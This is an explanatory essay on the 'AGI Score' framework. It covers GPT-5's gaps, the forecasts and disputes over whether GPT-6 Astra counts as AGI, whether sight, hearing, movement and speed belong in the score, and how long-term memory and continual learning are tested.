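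### What GPT-5 lacked, and Khoja's forecast

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott assessed how hard each gap in GPT-5's score would be to close. They sort advances in AI into three classes. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering is incremental. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as happened with the pretrained Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The table lists their judgements beside the points GPT-5 missed.

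| Domain | Points missing | Main gap | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 10 | Learning after training | Standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | Tasks with sound, images or computer use | Business as usual |
| Working Memory | 6 | Holding images and sounds in mind | Business as usual |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 6 | Invented facts | Business as usual |
| Visual Processing | 6 | Visual reasoning and everyday physics | Business as usual |
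| Auditory Processing | 4 | Voice quality and delays | Business as usual |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 3 | Patterns shown as images | Business as usual |
| General Knowledge | 1 | Not discussed | – |

They see no need for a paradigm shift, but their evidence is good for some rows and weak for others. For spatial tasks, they use measured progress. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, released 15 months apart, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7% on MindCube and by 27 points, to 70.8%, on the SPACE subset. At the same pace, a model would reach 80% on SPACE about five months after GPT-5 and 90% on MindCube after about 22 months, in mid-2027. Scores often rise more slowly near the top, so these dates may be too early.

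They rely on the fact that Anthropic's Claude models invent facts less often than GPT-5, which shows that current methods can do better. For sound, their main example is Sesame AI, a start-up whose voice models outperformed those of the largest companies. That makes better voices likely, but voice accounted for only one of the four points GPT-5 missed in that domain. The other three were for hearing speech sounds distinctly, keeping a rhythm and judging music.

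The case for optimism about everyday physics is weaker. Models scored barely above chance on IntPhys 2, and Khoja and Hiscott are optimistic because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. They mention that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks this ability may require more fundamental advances.

They are least sure about learning after training, where they cite the attention AI companies are giving the problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all recently talked about memory or ways to keep a model learning. These remarks show that the companies were working on the problem, but not that they were close to solving it.

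Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These estimates are his own, not his co-authors'. They imply that if no such model has been released by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance of one by the end of 2030 (0.30 ÷ 0.50).

The memory breakthrough matters more to this forecast than the essay makes clear. If engineers closed every other gap in the table, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 90%. To reach 95%, a system would still need at least 5 of the 10 points for long-term memory storage, or 9 if it also failed the test for invented facts. Khoja must therefore put the chance of a memory breakthrough by 2028 above his 50% forecast, because nearly everything else has to go right as well.

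A crude extrapolation gives a similar date. The score rose by about one point a month between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025. At that rate, it would take another 37 months to rise from 57% to 95%, until September 2028. But two scores are too few to establish a trend, and part of the gain came from adding sight and hearing to a text-only model, which can't be repeated.

Khoja and Hiscott were partly responding to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had put AGI about a decade away. They acknowledge that Karpathy may define AGI differently, so the two forecasts do not necessarily conflict. In a note on a repost of the essay, dated 30 December 2025 in his newsletter *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja writes that the latest models have made him more confident in the forecast. He kept the same probabilities and gave no scores for the new models.

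### No published scores for models of 2026

In August 2026, the project website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the totals still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No independent grader seems to have published a total for a 2026 model either.

The nearest thing to a later score is the AGI Society's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. The society is an organisation of researchers interested in AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports that the society separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. This separation helps because readers can easily mistake an untested ability for a missing one. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. The article mentions no total on the AGI Score.

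Astra's headline results give little indication of what its total would be. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) lists 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks; and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires working out the rules of unfamiliar games. Hendrycks and colleagues set no pass mark for any of these, so a direct comparison is impossible.

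By a rough comparison, which neither OpenAI nor Hendrycks and colleagues have made, the results in mathematics, software attacks and ARC-AGI-3 bear on at most one of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so better results there add nothing. Writing software attacks is specialist know-how, which the AGI Score leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3 as related to their card-sorting test of adaptation, which is worth 1 point. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also fell to 62.7% in the standard set-up, which does not preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves.

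Astra's results on MindCube, IntPhys 2 and SimpleQA, which tests for invented facts, would be much more informative than its headline results. Astra may have passed the thresholds on all three, which would be worth several points, but the headline results do not show whether it did.

### The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and suggested that people would look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the time when AGI was created. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* adds that he believed Astra qualified as AGI. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

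OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The evidence that Astra meets this standard is mixed. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model. It scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. Without results for people on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms them.

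Brockman seems to use a looser idea of AGI. According to Diario TI, he acknowledged in an interview that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement he had once imagined had not come. He emphasizes how a system behaves and whether it can learn and adapt.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions of AGI because, they argue, a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. A system could also fail their test and still do most paid work, for example if it excelled at office tasks but could not follow a rhythm.

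On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI, replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions. Expansión reports that Marcus thinks Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI because, despite its progress in areas such as programming, nobody has shown that it has the required abilities in general.

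Marcus is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the market research firm Forrester, criticises him for helping to develop that definition and then shifting the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint about consistency is fair, because nobody can satisfy critics if they choose a harder test each time a model improves.

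Forrester's analysts call Astra an early form of "competent" AGI, judging it by learning, collaboration and the ability to build tools. They admit that it learns only within a session, still collaborates unreliably and needs close human supervision. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework also has a "Competent" level, but its standard for that level is the median skilled adult. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra's launch, notes that even the 2025 update of that framework put AI at the lower "Emerging" level. The shared label could easily lead readers to think that Astra had met DeepMind's standard, which Forrester's three criteria do not test.

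Others objected to the evidence. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, said that a near-perfect score on it did not prove AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' complaints that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts, and that the software behind its best ARC-AGI-3 result is not available to OpenAI's rivals.

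If Astra learns only within a session, as claimed, it would not meet the definition that Marcus co-wrote. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory storage in a new session, so a system with that limit would get no points for it and could score at most 90%. Marcus would not need his ten requirements to conclude that Astra falls short. Forrester's analysts accept learning within a session, so they could agree with him about the limit and still call the system competent.

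## Whether sight, hearing, movement and speed belong in the score

Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound. Those points measure progress towards AGI if seeing and hearing are part of intelligence, but not if they are only ways of getting information into a mind. A similar doubt applies to speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues score, and to movement and touch, which they leave out.

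### Where the frameworks draw the line

CHC theory includes bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's work and treats ten as primary. The other six are smell, touch, the sense of one's own body, psychomotor abilities, psychomotor speed and specialised knowledge. Of these, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the five bodily ones, apart from a little psychomotor speed, so their boundary closely follows one that psychologists already recognise.

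"A Definition of AGI" aims to measure the mind, not its sensors or actuators (the parts that take in signals and produce movement), and treats physical work separately. It uses "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Its definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks, so an AGI in this sense might be unable to fix a tap.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), another proposal for scoring AI on CHC abilities, takes the same position. It accepts that a system could score 95% and still lack motor control, a sense of touch or the ability to find its way around a real place. It argues that these abilities matter for robots but need a separate assessment.

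Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind include motor control, defined as controlling a body or robotic actuators, and put it under generation, next to using a computer. They say touch, smell and the sense of temperature are useful for a system that cooks or works in a factory, but leave out the details because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligence. Donvito and Lieto go furthest, giving sensory and motor abilities half of their generality score.

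The distinction between a mind and its actuators is a good reason to ignore grip strength, but a weaker reason to ignore coordination. Balancing, timing a catch and judging how hard to hold an egg all take computation, which in people happens largely in the brain. A robot with excellent hands will still drop cups if its control software is poor. Hendrycks and colleagues do test reasoning about movement. In one of their visual questions, the system has to choose which of several coloured paths a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but a system can choose the right path without being able to move the zip along it.

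The better argument for leaving out movement is that most AI systems have no body, and if an evaluator put a system in a robot, the result would depend heavily on the robot. A simulated body would reduce that problem. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar approach when they use a virtual mouse to test how well a system moves a pointer.

### The argument that thinking needs a body

Donvito and Lieto base their weighting on embodied cognition, the view that thinking grows out of perceiving and acting and cannot be understood apart from them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, whom they cite, argues that people understand a concept partly by re-enacting the experiences behind it, so that someone who thinks about a heavy suitcase draws on traces of having lifted heavy things.

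The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related argument in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner could follow definitions from symbol to symbol forever without finding out what any of them refers to. On this view, a model trained only on text is in the same position. Its other abilities would be shallower than its test scores suggest, because the words it reasons with would not be connected to anything in the world.

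If the lack of a body damages reasoning or language, good tests of reasoning and language should reveal the damage. If they reveal none, an evaluator has little reason to take off half the marks, and if they reveal some, a large penalty for having no body would count it twice. The penalty makes more sense if the aim is to model human thought, as it is for Donvito and Lieto, because a model without a body leaves out part of what it is supposed to explain.

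Their formula is also very sensitive to vision, which they place in both halves of the score. They give each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, for no coverage, partial coverage or full coverage. Suppose a text-only system fully covers quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning and language. It gets

0.5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375

If its developers add sight and nothing else, the visual domain rises to 1. An evaluator might also count sight as partial coverage of the sensory/motor domain, and the score would then be

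0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Adding one sense would double the system's generality score. If the five domains had equal weights, the same change would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.9.

### The argument that text could be enough

Burnell and colleagues write that a system may not need every kind of input to behave intelligently, although each one probably helps. They argue that taking in text directly is in one sense easier than reading from a page, because the system does not have to pick out letters and words from an image. But direct text input also has drawbacks, such as trouble with spelling.

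Some of the best evidence that text alone can be enough comes from GPT-4's results. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for seeing or hearing but full marks for common sense, which they tested with questions such as what will probably happen to a glass bottle dropped on a concrete floor. GPT-4 could answer such questions, when they were put in words, because it had learned from the writing of people with physical experience.

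Learning from text may not be enough for questions asked in other forms. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if animated scenes are physically possible, most 2025 models did little better than guessing, while people were almost always right. Some of those models could probably have described in words how a bottle falls. This gap between describing events and judging them on video gives some support to the embodied view, though it could also mean that the models are bad at extracting information from video.

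A text-only system also depends on somebody to describe the world to it. If a model solves a visual puzzle from a written description, it has done the reasoning, but the person who wrote the description had to look at the puzzle and may have decided which features matter. Such a system could still give excellent written advice, but it would not know about a fire in the kitchen unless someone told it.

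### People who are blind or deaf

Fourati argues that an extreme weakness in any core ability, including perception, usually impairs a person significantly. Blindness does make many tasks harder, especially in a world that sighted people designed. But a blind judge or mathematician clearly has general intelligence, so an ability can matter in daily life without being necessary for general intelligence.

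The AGI Score does not make this distinction. A blind adult who took the tests as written would lose all 10 points for Visual Processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for induction from images, and could score no higher than 84%. Someone born deaf would lose most of the 12 points for hearing and remembering sounds. Since 100% stands for AGI, neither would qualify, however intelligent they were. When psychologists test blind people, they avoid this result by leaving out the visual tasks and relying on the verbal ones.

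Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they measure whether a system matches the versatility of a well-educated adult, and that most such adults can see and hear. That is a reasonable thing to measure. But a system could then score below 100% and still be as generally intelligent as a person, and a reader would need the separate scores to tell whether it was.

Helen Keller's life shows that a person can do without sight and hearing, but not that a mind can do without every sense. She lost both at 19 months, and later earned a university degree and wrote several books, but she learned language through touch. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. The AGI Score has 20 points for sight and hearing and none for touch. A text-only model has no contact with the world except through other people's words, so Keller's life is only limited evidence that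 such a model could be generally intelligent.

### The mouse pointer

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill but award 1 point for pointer fluency. The system must draw as many circles as it can in 30 seconds, sketch a rough dinosaur, or close browser tabs one by one with the X button. They explain that an AGI doesn't need a body, so it can use a virtual mouse, just as it uses virtual keys to write.

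The closest CHC ability is movement time, which in people depends on nerves and muscles. A model's result depends instead on how quickly it can find the X in a picture of the screen and how often the surrounding software sends it a new picture. This is useful to know about a system meant to operate a computer, but it has little to do with the human ability. Burnell and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by listing both computer control and motor control as ways of acting.

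### Speed

Speed fits the rule about minds and actuators worst, and it is worth ten times as many points as the mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring reading speed by how long a system takes to start answering a 100,000-token prompt, and writing speed by how fast it produces tokens. Both measures depend on the chips that run the model and on how many other people are using them, so the same model could gain or lose a point if its owner moved it to a different data centre.

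Hardware hardly matters for some tests. A person reading 250 words a minute would need five hours to read a prompt of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, and almost any system that can take in such a prompt will be faster. People and AI systems are much closer in reaction time. People press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, and the network delay for a model in a distant data centre can take up much of that time.

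Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties but regard it as partly cognitive, because how fast someone solves a problem depends on the strategy they choose. They also stress that speed matters in practice. A self-driving car has to notice hazards in time, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

For models that can reason before they answer, speed scores depend heavily on how long the model chooses to think. Reasoning time counts against the system, so a model that thinks for 20 seconds about whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger will fail a speed test that it could pass by answering at once. People also trade speed for accuracy, but a healthy adult does not need 20 seconds to compare two numbers. Choosing how much thought a question deserves is a cognitive skill, though it would probably fall under metacognition in DeepMind's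 list, not speed.

An evaluator could separate the two influences by running the model on the same hardware for every test and reporting the time beside each ability's score. Outsiders can do this only for models they can run themselves.

### Generating images

Visual Processing includes one point for making simple images, such as a black leather chair, one for complicated images and one for short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues relate these points to imagery, the narrow CHC ability to picture things in the mind. They acknowledge that an AI system makes an image by direct computation, whereas a person can imagine simple things but often needs tools to show others a complicated picture. They therefore treat the output as a proxy for imagination, and consider turning abstract ideas into new visual information a critical part of general intelligence today.

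The harder requests are the best argument for the proxy. One is for an image of Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups, with Lincoln barefoot and Washington in boots. The system has to keep track of what each man is doing and wearing, and if it puts the boots on Lincoln, it has failed to do so.

Producing a picture of a chair is a weaker proxy for the ability to imagine one. A company can let a language model pass requests to a separate image generator, and the system would earn the point even if the language model could not picture anything. Conversely, a system could imagine a scene accurately but have no way to draw it. Burnell and colleagues group speech, text and movement under generation because they consider the ability to produce an output partly separate from the ability to decide what to produce. Image generation would also be easier to interpret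 as output than as seeing.

### The score with and without the senses

Visual Processing and Auditory Processing are worth 10 points each, and 8 of the 10 points for Working Memory involve images or sounds. Removing these 28 points leaves a maximum of 72. GPT-4 keeps all 27 of its points and scores 37.5%, while GPT-5 loses 12 points and scores 45, or 62.5%.

Some of the remaining 72 points also need sight or hearing. Ten of them involve images, sound or a pointer, wholly or in part:

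- popular culture (1)
- induction from images (2)
- linking names with faces or voices in long-term memory (2)
- remembering a film (1)
- remembering a design (1)
- naming pictures quickly (1)
- sketching quickly (1)
- moving a mouse pointer (1)

GPT-4 probably earned none of these points. GPT-5 earned at most one, if its 2 points for induction came from text and its 4 for fluency came from the verbal tasks. Removing these items as well leaves GPT-4 with 27 points out of 62 and GPT-5 with 44 or 45.

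The table compares these totals with other choices of scope. Its last two rows assume that neither model gets any credit for bodily abilities.

| What counts | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published AGI Score | 100 | 27% | 57% |
| Without Speed | 90 | 27% | 60% |
| Without sight, hearing and working memory for them | 72 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Also without the ten other points | 62 | 44% | 71–73% |
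| With smell, touch, body sense, psychomotor abilities and psychomotor speed added at 10 points each | 150 | 18% | 38% |
| With half the weight on bodily abilities | – | 13.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in every row, but its score ranges from 28.5% to 73%. People who accept the same test results could therefore disagree that widely about how close GPT-5 is to a human mind.

Leaving out the senses also gives more weight to everything else. Long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 has no points, rises from 10% of the total to 14% when 72 points remain. It drops to about 10% when 62 remain, because four of the ten additional points removed come from it. A system that could only read and write would still score well short of 100% if it could not remember yesterday's conversation.

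### How well models see and hear

Results on the tests named in the AGI Score suggest that sight was a weakness in 2025, though an uneven one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 81.1% on CharXiv, which tests reading charts in scientific papers, just above the pass mark of 80%. It reported 65.7% on ERQA, which includes the question about the zip and has the same pass mark. OpenAI let the model reason at length on both tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues used the "Auto" setting, so their results may have been lower.

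Models did far worse at reading the time from pictures of clocks. On ClockBench, published in September 2025, people got about 89% right and the best model about 13%. Reading a clock takes little knowledge or reasoning, so the most likely explanation is that the models could not judge the positions of the hands accurately. A system needs at least 80% on ClockBench to earn the points for visual reasoning, so GPT-5 would have earned none even with a perfect score on the other four tests.

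Some of the pass marks are also hard for people to reach. VSI-Bench asks about distances, directions and the layout of rooms in videos. People averaged about 79% when its makers tested them, so the average person would narrowly miss the pass mark of over 80%. IntPhys 2 gives clearer evidence of a weakness in the models because people find it easy.

Hearing was uneven in another way. Transcribing speech was no longer difficult. In 2022, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper had a word error rate below 3% on the clean LibriSpeech recordings, compared with 5.83% for people. But GPT-5 got no points for telling similar speech sounds apart, following a rhythm or judging music, although many of the questions, such as which of two piano notes is higher, are easy for people. When transcribing, a model can also use its knowledge of language to guess a word it has not heard clearly, but that knowledge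 doesn't help with a nonsense word or a drumbeat.

All the results for GPT-5 and its contemporaries are at least a year old, and GPT-6 Astra's headline scores give little information about sight and hearing.

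## Testing long-term memory and continual learning

GPT-5 scored zero in only one of the ten domains, Long-Term Memory Storage. The score is due more to how developers build and run language models than to the difficulty of the questions, and people disagree about whether software that works around the problem should earn points.

### Why a model forgets when a session ends

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training, and they store its knowledge of subjects such as history, grammar and chemistry. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so the model uses the same numbers for every user, and answering a question does not change them.

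Within a session, a model seems to remember what the user said earlier because the software passes it the conversation so far with each new message, up to the limit of the context window. A new session starts with an empty conversation. If a woman tells a model in the morning that she has moved to Lisbon, it can use this for the rest of the session. In a new session that afternoon, it can still state that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, because that fact is in the weights, but not that she lives there.

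A system with long-term memory storage would remember that someone had moved and use that information weeks later. Continual learning is the broader term for learning from new experience after training without losing earlier knowledge. It covers skills and lessons from mistakes as well as facts.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a single context window as far too small to hold everything an agent has experienced and learned. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 290,000 words in two days, or roughly 380,000 tokens, and about 1.3 million tokens in a week. Several models accept a million tokens at once, which is enough for two days of speech but not a week, and video takes up far more tokens than speech.

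### The memory tests

Hendrycks and colleagues divide long-term memory into three parts. Associative memory (4 points) links previously unrelated things, meaningful memory (3 points) retains the gist of events and stories, and verbatim memory (3 points) retains exact wording or layout.

| Type | What the system must remember | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Links between names, faces, voices and facts | 2 | See a face and give the name, or say that the face is new |
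| Associative | A user's preferences and corrections | 1 | Sign formal emails "Best" and emails to the user's partner "Love" |
| Associative | A procedure | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher learned earlier by name |
| Meaningful | A story | 1 | Explain the characters' motives in a new 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | A film | 1 | Answer questions about the main conflict |
| Meaningful | Events and their context | 1 | Say whether the user mentioned one topic before or after another |
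| Verbatim | A short text | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof |
| Verbatim | A set of items | 1 | Name the words on a list |
| Verbatim | A design | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram with its labels |

Graders must run every test in a new session, so that the system can't rely on its context window, and must turn off external tools such as internet search. Between learning and testing, the system usually goes through 48 hours' or a week's "worth of experiences". The wording suggests that the amount of experience matters rather than clock time. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify how much text, sound or video makes up 48 hours, so one grader could use a few hundred emails and another two days of continuous video.

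One item for preferences and corrections tests whether a new fact replaces an old one. The user tells the system, "I now weigh 160 lbs not 155 lbs but am the same height." After a week's worth of experience, the user asks for their body mass index without mentioning their weight. The system has to recall the height and the updated weight. For someone 5 feet 9 inches tall, the right answer is 23.6, and a system that used the old weight would answer 22.9.

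In the item for procedures, the user teaches the system to clean a type of dataset in three steps: put the values in column A on a common scale, remove the extreme values from column B, and replace the entries in column C with codes from a dictionary. After a week's worth of experience, the user asks the system to clean a dataset of this type. The system must recognise the type, recall the steps and reproduce the dictionary. Reproducing the dictionary tests verbatim memory, although the point counts towards associative memory.

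The word-list item is the only one with a numerical pass mark. The system sees 10 to 20 words and must name them after 48 hours' worth of experience. Its answer must include at least 90% of the listed words, and at least 90% of the words in its answer must come from the list. A system shown 20 words passes if it names 18 of them and adds one wrong word (18 ÷ 20 = 90% and 18 ÷ 19 ≈ 95%), but fails if it adds three wrong words (18 ÷ 21 ≈ 86%). Few people could name 18 out of 20 unrelated words two days after seeing them once, so this mark is stricter than the comparison with a well-educated adult justifies.

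Other items are closer to tests for people. In one, the system learns the names of cartoon aliens, much as people do in the Woodcock–Johnson test Memory for Names. A gap of 48 hours or a week is within the range allowed by the delayed version of that test.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 got 0 points on every item. With frozen weights, a new session and no tools, they had no way to retain the information, so the scores were predictable without running the tests. The zeros show that both systems lacked a storage mechanism, but not how well they would remember if they had one.

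### Whether saved notes and retrieval should count

Many products can use information from earlier sessions even though their models have frozen weights. ChatGPT has saved notes about its users since 2024 and has drawn on past conversations since 2025. With saved notes, the model writes a short line such as "lives in Lisbon" to a file, and the software adds the file to the context window in each new session. With retrieval, the software splits old conversations into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks a question, the software adds the passages with the most similar vectors to the context window.

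Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. One is to load everything, such as an entire codebase, into a very long context window. They object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another is to connect the model to a search tool. This makes up for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, but it also hides the lack of a lasting, updatable store of private experience.

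Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss saved notes by name, and their only example of a forbidden tool is internet search. A grader therefore has to decide whether a built-in notes file is a tool or part of the system. ChatGPT already had both memory features when GPT-5 came out, so Hendrycks and colleagues probably turned them off or did not count them when they gave GPT-5 a zero.

Retrieval differs from human memory. *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in the usual set-up stored items never fade, retrieving them changes nothing, and their order in time does not matter. In people, memories fade without use, recalling one thing can make another harder to recall, and the brain gradually turns memories of events into general knowledge. When the question is whether the user mentioned X before Y, a search by meaning may find both passages without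 showing which came first. Engineers can fix that by storing dates, but turning events into general knowledge is harder to imitate. Someone who has handled a hundred complaints learns to sense which customers will escalate, and no single stored passage contains that knowledge.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would score the whole system, whatever its mechanism, and point out that the human brain has modules too. They judge memory by how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately, so a notes file that works counts as memory. They also want systems to retain new knowledge and skills over time, so a system that learned only within a session would fall short.

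Their rule that people should have the same tools as the system makes it awkward to test the memory of a system that keeps a notes file. If people could use a notebook, they would copy down the phone number, the limerick and the word list, and the tests would no longer distinguish a good memory from a bad one. An evaluator can avoid this by treating the notes file as part of the system, like a region of the brain, but could equally treat it as a tool, like a notebook.

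Whether a notes file should count as long-term memory depends on the purpose of the score. It is enough for someone choosing an assistant, but it may not be for someone estimating how close AI is to a human mind. A person with amnesia who keeps a careful diary can look up who visited yesterday, but still has amnesia. The tests can't settle this, because most of them measure plain recall, which a file does well.

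If the memory features counted and earned full marks, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 67%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 37%. Text notes alone could earn at most 6 of the 10 points, which would bring GPT-5 to 63%, because the other 4 involve faces, voices, films or designs. The full 10 points equal a third of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a company could add them without retraining the model. They would also make the 95% in Khoja's forecast easier to reach.

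### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on what the software running it, called a harness, let it keep. The player has to work out each game's rules by playing, so it helps a great deal to remember earlier moves and the reasons for them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep throughout a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

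| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and the best on the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000. Across the cases that Astra solved with both, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. The harness also affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

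Press reports often missed this distinction. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

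OpenAI had argued in July that the harness was holding its models back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same measure. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show a similar effect.

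OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its products use. People who played the games could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage relative to them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed by deciding for itself what to write down. It now publishes results from both setups, clearly labeled. Graders of the AGI Score could likewise report one total with a product's memory features and one without.

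Neither of Astra's scores shows long-term memory storage. Both harnesses help the model remember within a game, but even a score of 99.9% doesn't show whether Astra would play a game better because it had played a similar one the week before. The result would therefore earn no points in Hendrycks and colleagues' memory domain.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers who want a system to keep what it learns can change the model's weights, change a store outside the weights, or do both. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, expresses this in one formula:

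(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is everything the system keeps outside them, such as notes, and e is new experience. U is the procedure that turns e into changes to θ and s. When the weights are frozen, all learning goes into s.

Changing a network's weights looks like the closest match to human learning, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network has already learned. This happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, calculates a × x + b × y. Both weights start at 1, so the network correctly answers 2 when x and y are both 1. If it is then trained to answer 3 when x is 1 and y is 0, only a changes, because y is 0, and a rises to 3. The network now gets the new answer right, but when x and y are both 1, it answers 4 instead of 2.

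With weights of 3 and −1, the model would answer both questions correctly, and training on the two examples together would produce those weights. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by replaying old examples alongside new ones. Replay takes more computation as a system gains experience, because there are more old examples to repeat.

A LoRA adapter limits the damage in another way. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that the model adds to them. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, an adapter of rank 16 (a measure of its size) has about 131,000 numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might take the form of an adapter that keeps changing as the system gains experience. A company could also store one user's facts in a separate adapter instead of in weights that all users share.

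### Experiments on learning facts in the weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that adapters did not prevent forgetting. They taught a small model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts, one at a time, using many paraphrases of each, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions unrelated to the training. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% after training with LoRA adapters.

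Their own method reduced the fall to 11%, while the model learned the new facts just as well. They replaced one of the model's layers with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that were most specific to it. They gave each slot a score, which is high if the new text uses it a lot and other texts rarely do:

score = share of the new text's slot use × log((1,000 + 1) ÷ (number of ordinary batches that use the slot + 1))

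The "ordinary batches" are 1,000 samples of general text. A slot that all 1,000 use gets log(1), which is zero, so the method does not update it, while a slot that only nine use gets about 4.6. This weighting protects slots that help with general tasks such as grammar. When the researchers updated every slot that the new text used, the model again forgot a great deal.

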